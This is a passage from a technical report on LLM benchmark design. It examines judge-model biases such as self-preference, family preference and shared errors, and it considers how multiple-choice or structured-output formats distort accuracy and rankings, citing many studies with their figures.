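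2. The judge favours its own output, which is *self-preference*, or that of a related model, which is *family preference*. For example, two models both answer "Canberra" and explain it equally well, but the judge usually prefers the explanation that it wrote.
3. The judge's own answers are better. If its model answers 90% of the questions correctly and a rival answers 60%, a fair judge will prefer its own answers more often.

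Switching to a judge from another developer may remove self-preference, but it removes a shared error only if the new judge gets the answer right. If a judge favours its own answers because they are better, the preference needs no correction, though a measurement that ignores answer quality will count it as bias.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, to study the errors that models share. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

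| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option if models chose at random | Same wrong option in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Chance agreement is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, had no public connection that the researchers knew of, but they chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other than weak models did, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

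Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so a strong judge from a different developer is less independent than it seems. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), compares two models' mistakes and corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them on this measure.

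Some of this overlap may come from the questions. Accurate models answer the easy ones correctly, so the questions they miss may contain an unusually tempting wrong option or have a wrong answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. The paper calculates that if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. Its actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. When all 37 models choose the same option and it is marked wrong, the answer key is worth checking because it may be wrong.

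A model's confidence doesn't reveal a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. There were six questions that all four models got wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are.

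### What shared errors do to a model's score

Kim and colleagues also took the most accurate model from each developer on Helm and used its answers as the key for marking the other models. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the judge and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

For example, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and two models choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both miss.

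| Number of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 60 | 90 |
| Model and judge are both right | 55 | 76 |
| Model and judge are both wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 9 | 3.6 |
| Judge marks the model right | 64 | 79.6 |

The weaker model gains 9 points from errors it shares with the judge and loses 5 on questions that it answered correctly but the judge did not. The stronger model loses 14 points on such questions and appears no better than the judge.

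In the experiment, some judges inflated the scores of models from their own developer by an especially large amount. Kim and colleagues connect this with self-preference. However, no judge read any responses. A response counted as correct whenever it matched the judge's own answer, so similar answers alone were enough to produce what looks like favouritism.

### Shared errors in the solver formula

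The previous section gave the probability that a judge without a key ranks a correct response above an incorrect one as (1 + c − r) / 2. Here c is the judge's competence, and r is the probability that its own answer matches the incorrect response. Let s be the probability that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The judge is wrong with probability 1 − c, so:

r = s × (1 − c)

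With the Helm figure of 60% and a competence of 0.4, r is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The ranking probability is then (1 + 0.4 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.52, which is barely better than a coin toss. The table compares this with other values.

| Judge's competence | No shared wrong answers (s = 0) | Random choice among three wrong options (s = 0.33) | Helm average (s = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
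| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Shared errors matter most for judges that often don't know the answer. They also raise the competence a judge needs to do better than chance. This threshold is s / (1 + s), where s is the chance that the judge and the model give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is 25% when errors are spread evenly over three wrong options and 37.5% at the Helm average.

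These figures probably make the judge look better than it is. The formula compares a correct response with an incorrect one, so it applies only to questions that at least one model got wrong. Those questions are harder than average, and the judge probably does worse on them than it does overall.

### Whether free text protects against shared errors

Models can share misconceptions even in free text, where two models that guess are unlikely to give the same wrong answer because they aren't choosing from a short list. If a judge treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will accept "Sydney", "the capital is Sydney, in New South Wales" and "the city with the famous opera house", because it compares meanings.

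The leaderboard figures allow a rough estimate of how much agreement would remain. Suppose that a share m of joint errors comes from a common misconception, and that in all other cases the models agree only at the chance rate g. The observed agreement is then:

s = m + (1 − m) × g

For Helm, s is 0.60 and g is 0.33, so m is about 0.40. The same calculation for Hugging Face gives an m of about 0.34. In free text, g is close to 0, so only m remains. A judge with a competence of 0.4 would then have a ranking probability of about 0.58 to 0.60, which is better than the 0.52 calculated above but well below the 0.70 for a judge with no shared errors.

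The true figure for free text could be lower, because test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, and two models may both choose an option that neither would have produced unprompted. It could also be higher, because the calculation uses an average over many weak models, and more accurate models share more errors. Only a direct count on free-text answers, with wrong answers grouped by meaning, would settle the question.

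### Panels of judges

If judges make mistakes independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than a typical single judge, and its accuracy improves as the panel grows. Shared errors break the assumption of independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

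In the main test, the judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The task is similar to a matcher's job of deciding whether one answer entails another, but the judges did not grade answers.

Kohli calculates the effective number of votes in four steps:

1. For each judge, record a 1 for every item that it gets wrong and a 0 for every item that it gets right.
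2. Calculate the correlation between two judges' lists. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same items.
3. Average the correlation over all pairs of judges. Call the result φ.
4. For a panel of k judges, calculate k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and the errors of every pair of judges have correlation φ, the average over k judges has variance σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average over n independent judges would have variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the panel.

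The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would provide 1.95, and an unlimited number would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The table compares the panel's majority vote with its most accurate member. AlphaNLI is a slightly different task, in which the judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations.

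| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy reached about 94%, 22 points more than the real panel. All nine real judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, but about 29 of those labels were wrong. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or using a standard statistical method for combining unreliable raters, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

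The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best without human labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Factual questions with a single correct answer could give a different correlation.

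Voting has failed on factual questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting doesn't provide a way to tell which one.

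### How researchers measure self-preference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early comparison of model judges with people, found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But people and models can value different qualities in a chatbot's answer, so the models didn't necessarily favour these answers because they had written them.

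When answers are definitely right or wrong, researchers can compare how often a judge prefers its own response with how often its response is really better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that this difference combines two errors. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own response is better. Let w be the probability that the judge chooses its own response when it is better, and u the probability that it does so when it is worse. Then:

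bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − w)

Suppose a judge's own response is better in 80% of comparisons. The judge picks it in 90% of those, but also picks its own response in 40% of the comparisons it should lose. The bias, measured as undeserved wins minus undeserved losses, is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0, so the judge appears fair even though it often gives itself undeserved wins.

Looking at u alone avoids this cancellation but leaves another problem. A judge usually writes a wrong response because it doesn't know the answer, and then it can't reliably recognise a right one. If it guesses, it will choose its own response half the time without favouring it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a comparison:

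1. Find a question on which the judge's response is worse than a rival's.
2. Measure the probability that the judge chooses its own response over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's response with one from another model that is also worse than the rival's, and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

The question and the rival stay the same, so the judge's ignorance should affect both probabilities about equally. Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to the set-ups of four earlier studies, making 37,448 comparisons in all. The table gives some of the results. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and XSum contains news articles to summarise.

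| Task | Judge | Chooses its own worse response | Excess over other models' worse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| XSum | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

On average, the comparison explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. The remainder varied widely between judges. Some large models, especially in the Qwen2.5 series, still favoured their own wrong answers by 10 to 20 points, while GPT-4 was more likely to choose an inferior summary when another model had written it. Several of the largest effects are based on few examples, such as 20 for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH-500.

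Even the remainder may reflect the judge's mistaken beliefs rather than favouritism. A judge that thinks Sydney is Australia's capital has a reason to choose its own answer, "Sydney", over "Canberra", but no reason to choose another model's "Melbourne". To test this explanation, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so the judge's beliefs probably don't explain all of the remainder.

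Earlier work suggested that judges favour their own responses less when they reason step by step before giving a verdict. With the new comparison, reasoning first did not consistently help, and Qwen models often favoured their own responses more when they did it.

### Preference for related models

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded its own output. For each of 194 prompts, each judge compared the responses from every pair of families in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments.

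To test whether judges favour their own family, Awuni and colleagues kept the responses the same and changed the judge. They asked, for example, whether Qwen's responses do better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. Comparing how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks the others would make strong families look biased, because their responses deserve to win more often. A score of 0.5 in the table means that a family wins half its comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

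| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from other judges | Bias by the obvious measure | Bias with responses held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

When the responses are held fixed, the Qwen and Yi model families have the same bias, 7.6 percentage points. The obvious measure of bias makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because it mostly ranks families by quality. The correlation between a family's apparent bias and its strength is 0.95.

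The same-family advantage remained after the researchers accounted for response length, similarity of style and, on a subset, human verdicts about which response was better. But the judges were not very good at the task. They reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, and the panel agreed with human consensus only 57.1% of the time. The prompts also asked for generally helpful answers, which leave more room for taste than a factual test does.

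Judges may favour same-family responses largely because the wording resembles what they would have written. A language model assigns a probability to each next word or word fragment, so researchers can measure how predictable a response is to a particular judge. On average, judges gave each word or fragment a probability of about 0.50 in same-family responses, compared with 0.25 in responses from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the preference, because predictability could be a sign of some other similarity.

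Panels are more useful against this bias than against shared errors. If three judges come from different developers, at most one can favour any given family, and the other two can outvote it. But in Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a panel that represented the four families equally.

### A medical test with current models

Most of the models in these experiments are one or two years old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models from four developers each answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

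For each answer, the researchers calculated:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Lower ranks are better. If the other judges place an answer fourth on average and the judge that wrote it places it second, the rank bias is 2. Every judge favoured its own answers on this measure, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. The table shows five of the eight judges.

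| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Rank bias | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column would be a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always put its own answer first, but most of the other judges nearly always put that answer first too. The two Qwen models usually placed their own answers low, but still higher than the other judges placed them.

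Raw scores can also hide a judge's preference for its own answers, because a strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own near the top. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

In a second test, the models held simulated consultations with a patient, and the average rank bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Judges in both tests also preferred longer responses. Answers to physicians' questions ranked 1.31 places higher for each doubling in length, which is about as large as the advantage judges gave their own answers.

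Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting physicians' verdicts, so nobody yet knows which rankings were medically sound. Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences in answer quality, but not differences in what the judges know or get wrong. If a model recommends an outdated dose, it will probably approve of that dose as a judge, while judges with different information object to it. A model can also be right about its own answer when the other seven judges are wrong. The rank bias therefore combines favouritism with consistency about medical facts, and the two are hard to separate without an answer key.

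### What author labels change

Hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the bias in the medical test. On 200 questions whose answers the judges ranked under both conditions, the average rank bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Judges evidently favour their own answers even without names, and Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

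More explicit labels can have a large effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models select ready-made sentences instead of writing their own, so that the judges could not recognise their own phrasing. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

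With no labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of the difference came from quality, because some models made selections that nearly every judge rated highly. The researchers accounted for this and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality falling on two adjacent scores. This left an average advantage of 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 points when all ten judges were included. A further analysis that kept all ten but allowed each a different bias found no significant overall preference.

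The researchers then labelled selections either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely.

| Who made the selection | Label "your own selection" | Label "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and the real author made almost no difference. Scores were higher with the "own" label than with no label, and lower with the "other" label. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

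The two experiments used different labels, which may explain why their results differ. Ansari and colleagues showed the judge the models' names, but a judge may not recognise its own name. Chae and colleagues told the judge that a selection was its own. A benchmark should therefore hide both names and hints about authorship from the judge, but the medical results show that this isn't enough when the responses contain recognisable prose.

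### Error rates on a judge's own answers

Krumdick and colleagues also looked for self-preference in their finance and mathematics experiment. On average, judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of others. This held for every type of answer key, and the gap was especially large when the judge had no key or used its own answer as the key. With a human-written key, judges made fewer errors of both kinds, and the gap shrank but did not disappear.

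A judge can make lenient errors more often on its own answers than on other models' without favouring its own. Its own wrong answers are all to questions it failed, while other models' wrong answers include some to questions it can answer. Suppose that, whoever wrote the answer, a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't answer and 10% of wrong answers to questions it can. Its lenient error rate on its own answers is then 60%. If half of the other models' wrong answers are to questions the judge failed, its rate on their answers is 35%.

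The human-written key weakens this explanation, because it gives the judge the right answers to questions it had failed. The gap that remained with the key is therefore better evidence of a real preference for its own answers. But that gap could also come from difficulty, if wrong answers to the hardest questions are harder to detect even with a key. Roytburg and colleagues' method could separate these explanations by comparing the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

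### Circular prompts and keys

A benchmark can also favour certain answers through its instructions. Suppose a team tells its own model to cite sources and discuss alternatives, then tells the judge to reward answers that do so. The model will beat a rival that received only the question, even if both give the same facts. The judge has followed its instructions, but the score partly measures whether the model was given the marking criteria.

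Ansari and colleagues tested whether their grading criteria had caused the bias they found. Their main instructions asked judges to score accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness before ranking the answers. On 100 questions, they removed these criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before, and the judges chose the same top answer 87% of the time. The written criteria therefore did not cause the bias, although the judges may have learned similar criteria in training.

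Grading is more directly circular when the judge writes its own answer key. If it writes "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, that wrong answer will match the key whether it comes from the judge's own model or another. Krumdick and colleagues found that using a judge's own answers as the key increased self-preference compared with using no key. They warn that model-written keys might increase bias even when people have verified them, but they did not study this in detail.

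### Why an answer key should reduce both problems

With an answer key, a judge model that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia can still mark "Sydney" wrong because it doesn't match "Canberra". The key also reduces the effect of the judge's writing preferences, because a short answer that matches should pass however it is written.

Studies of graders given answer keys have found little sign of favouritism on short answers. Chandak and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models whether the matcher came from DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba. If each matcher had strongly favoured its own developer's models, the ranking should have changed with the matcher. In Lin's experiment, models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded their own exam answers and each other's. Differences in the answers and in the graders' general strictness explained 95.8% of the variation in scores, so favouritism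 could explain at most the remaining 4.2%. This evidence is indirect, and it rules out strong favouritism more convincingly than weak favouritism.

The results are less reassuring for longer answers, where a grader has more to interpret and its preferences can affect the result more. Krumdick and colleagues' judges still accepted more of their own wrong answers even when they had a complete worked solution. In Belmadani and colleagues' medical test, some graders with reference answers were more likely to reject acceptable responses from a model that wrote concisely. Pombal and colleagues (2026), cited by Ansari and colleagues, found self-preference even when judges only had to answer yes or no to a list of objective criteria.

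A key also leaves several kinds of shared error in place:

- **The key may contain the same mistake.** If a model drafted the key, as GPT-4 did for MT-Bench, a related model may repeat its errors and get credit for them.
- **The grader may misjudge equivalence.** If the grader and the tested model both confuse two drugs with similar names, the grader may accept one when the key gives the other.
- **The key may not cover everything in the response.** If the grader and the tested model have both learned that Orwell was American, a key that gives only his name won't expose the error.
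- **The grader may overrule the key.** If a grader trusts its own knowledge over a correct key, a misconception that it shares with the tested model passes after all.

GPT-5.6 Luna is the only grader Artificial Analysis uses for HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience. It belongs to the same model series as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, the two judges with the largest rank bias in the medical test. But those two were ranking long answers without an answer key, and HLE-Diamond's short answers leave Luna much less to decide. The medical result is a reason to check Luna's verdicts on OpenAI's models separately from its verdicts on others, but it isn't evidence that Luna favours OpenAI's models.

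## Restricting answers to one or two words or to a list of options

Benchmark authors don't need a model grader if they restrict answers enough for a simple program to mark them, but each restriction changes what the test measures.

### One question in five formats

One example is the question "Why does the Moon show phases?" The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and we see a changing share of that half as the Moon orbits the Earth. A common mistake is to attribute the phases to the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses. The table starts with the least restricted format.

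| Format | Example of a correct answer | What a program can check | Understanding no longer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | An account of the lit half, the orbit, the positions at new and full moon, and why eclipses are different | Length and the presence of certain words | None of these points, if the marking criteria cover them |
| Sentence | As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see a changing share of its sunlit half | The same | Where the Moon is at each phase, and how phases differ from eclipses |
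| Phrase | changing view of its sunlit half | Whether the phrase is on a list, which will lack most rewordings | What makes the view change |
| One or two words | its orbit | Whether the words are on a list | How the orbit produces phases |
| Choice of four | D | Whether the letter is right | Producing an explanation at all |

A paragraph-length answer shows the most understanding, but a program can't mark it, and a human or model grader needs detailed criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute mostly uses open questions with answers of 100 to 400 words. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) explains that such questions are closer to how people use chatbots, and that models can solve multiple-choice questions by ruling out wrong options. It also warns that a question must ask for everything the criteria reward, such as two reasons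 if a full mark requires two.

The one-word format loses more than its length suggests. Someone who thinks that the orbit carries the Moon into the Earth's shadow would also answer "its orbit", so the program would mark a misconception correct. A choice from four options can do better here, because it can offer the misconception as an alternative:

- A. The Earth's shadow covers part of it
- B. Clouds hide part of it
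- C. It gives off varying amounts of light
- D. We see a changing share of its sunlit half as it orbits the Earth

But a model can now reach D by elimination. It could even pick D without reading the question, because D is the longest and most detailed option.

A test can restrict answers in three ways, which are easy to confuse but have different drawbacks. It can show the model a list of options. It can require a short answer with no reasoning before it. Or it can let the model reason freely and require only that the response end with a short answer.

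### Shortcuts in the options

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions left out of training. The last column of the table rescales its accuracy so that 0% matches guessing and 100% is a perfect score.

| Test | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from options alone | Rescaled |
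|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image.

Some of the clues are easy to spot. In an MMLU-Pro biology question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option lists six cell components and is much longer than the other nine. In a question about the entropy of a gas, the correct option, "0", is the only one without a unit.

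Attempts to remove such clues can fail. People found that they could often answer TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out of several options, so TruthfulQA v2 gives each question only one right and one wrong option. The trained model still scored 83% on it. The model also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of the everyday reasoning test HellaSwag, compared with 87% on the original.

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which makes a lucky guess less likely. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are easier to recognise as wrong.

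These figures show how much a model can learn to exploit, and an ordinary model may exploit less. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may not rely on the clues. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave the options alone to models without training them on the task, and MMLU-Pro was harder to exploit than MMLU for nearly all the models without built-in reasoning. The larger set of options therefore helps against models that have not learned its patterns, but a developer could undo the benefit by training a model on similar material.

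### Scores and rankings with and without options

When a model sees the question too, options help in ways that have nothing to do with careless test writing. A model can guess, rule out alternatives, or notice that its own result is missing from the list and try again. Guessing is easy to account for. If a model knows the answer to a share F of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest, its expected score is:

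F + (1 − F) / k

Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above this level exploitation. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly in free text should score 70% with four options. If it scores 90%, guessing accounts for 10 of the 30 extra points and exploiting the options accounts for the other 20.

They compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw only the question, and the gap was even larger for models trained to reason at length. Models sometimes worked out a wrong answer and picked the option closest to it, but this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

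The true gap is probably smaller, because a program marked the free-text answers. Raman and colleagues excluded questions whose reference answers the program could not handle, but it could still reject a correct answer that was worded unexpectedly. Such errors would lower only the free-text scores.

Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem by grading free-text answers with a matcher. On GPQA-Diamond, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored about 60%. Guessing at random among four options would add 10 points to a score of 60%, so it explains at most about half of that drop.

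They also tested multiple choice on the MATH competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results agreed only weakly with the correctness of its free-text answers (Scott's pi of 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but got the problem wrong in free text. Matchers agreed almost perfectly with the program that checked those free-text answers.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matcher and the program grade the same response, while the multiple-choice result comes from a separate attempt at the problem. A model that solves a problem only some of the time would sometimes get different results even on two free-text attempts. The large share of lenient errors is better evidence against multiple choice, because random variation between attempts should produce errors in both directions.

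Another version of multiple choice shows the model one option at a time and asks whether it is correct. The model gets the mark only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the others. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% this way, close to its 52% in free text, but pi was still only 0.43. The average score was nearly right because errors on individual problems cancelled out.

Answer options inflate some models' scores more than others, so removing them also changed the rankings of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues tested. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, and Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropped in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that the models that rose were tuned for conversation, where nobody supplies options, but did not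 test this explanation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the specific changes are weak evidence about current rankings.

A test can limit the advantage that options give by showing them late. In one of Raman and colleagues' formats, the model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must reply with a single letter. Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as models could reason only before they saw the options. Reasoning models can't easily take such a test, because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Models apparently also use the options to fix their answers, because most models' accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points when the researchers replaced the correct option in some questions with "No other option is correct", even though the models had worked on the question beforehand.

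Giving models a list of options doesn't always help them. In *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, some models did worse when they had to match their finished reasoning to an option than when they just gave the answer. Lengthening the list has no consistent effect. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared 5 options with 11 on 300 school mathematics problems. The difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o or the Llama models, but Google's Gemma did much better with the shorter list in two of three comparisons.

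### Short answers with and without room to reason

A language model produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time, and it can use what it has already written. If it has to begin with the final answer, it can't work anything out in writing first. This matters for problems that take several steps, though probably little for a question like "Who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*?"

Most recent experiments test a related restriction, requiring the model to respond in a format that software can read, such as JSON, which uses named fields. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond questions and logic puzzles. The models answered either freely or in one of four formats, each with one field for reasoning and another for the answer. In some runs the researchers only instructed the model to use the format, and in others they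 also enforced it through constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any next word or word fragment that would break the format's rules.

The table shows the average change in accuracy across tasks and formats, in percentage points, for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Accuracy when answering freely | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
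| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models in the study lost accuracy on average, but the three newer closed models did not when the format was requested but not enforced. A benchmark that requires JSON could therefore rank an open-weight model below a closed one that is no better at the task.

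For the open-weight models, most of the loss in accuracy came from requesting a format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed it even when the format was not enforced. Enforcement raised the share of responses in valid form from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy stayed about the same. The models scored 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when a format was requested, and 55.7% when it was also enforced.

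*Constrained Decoding* (2026) is more favourable to enforcement. It argues that enforcement should not reduce accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the enforced rules all agree, because it then removes only invalid responses. In its experiments, models did consistently better with enforcement than without it when the prompt and output format were the same. This conflicts with the small additional loss that Lee and colleagues measured. Both works agree, however, that a model reasoning inside JSON can do worse than one reasoning freely, and this comparison matters more to a benchmark author choosing a format.

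Much of the loss seems to come from having less room to reason. Formatted responses were shorter than free ones in 71% of Lee and colleagues' pairs, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the format changed the length most. The worst case was GPT-5.4 nano with enforced XML, another structured format. On mathematics problems, it often filled the answer field with a remark such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. Its accuracy with one prompt was 29.5%, compared with 86.7% for the older GPT-5 nano with the same prompt.

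A format can also make a model reason when it otherwise wouldn't. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered logic puzzles freely, 16% of its responses were guesses without any working. The compulsory reasoning field prevented this, and some of the model's scores rose.

Letting a model reason before it answers in the required format recovers most of the lost accuracy. In one experiment, open-weight models answered freely and then copied their answer into the format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it significantly in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In another version, the models reasoned in a hidden scratchpad first. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 combinations. The two-step method roughly doubles the amount of text the model produces.

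*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports the same pattern on mathematics problems. Performance recovered whenever models reasoned freely before giving the structured answer, whichever method produced the structure. Without this step, weaker models lost a lot of accuracy, while models with spare capacity coped with the format.

The order of the fields therefore matters. Alves and Vermeersch required JSON with a short answer first and a detailed answer second, so their model had to answer before explaining. This probably did little harm on questions whose answer is in a given passage, but for a mathematics problem the explanation should come first. A benchmark can still grade just the short answer.

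### Finding the final answer in a response

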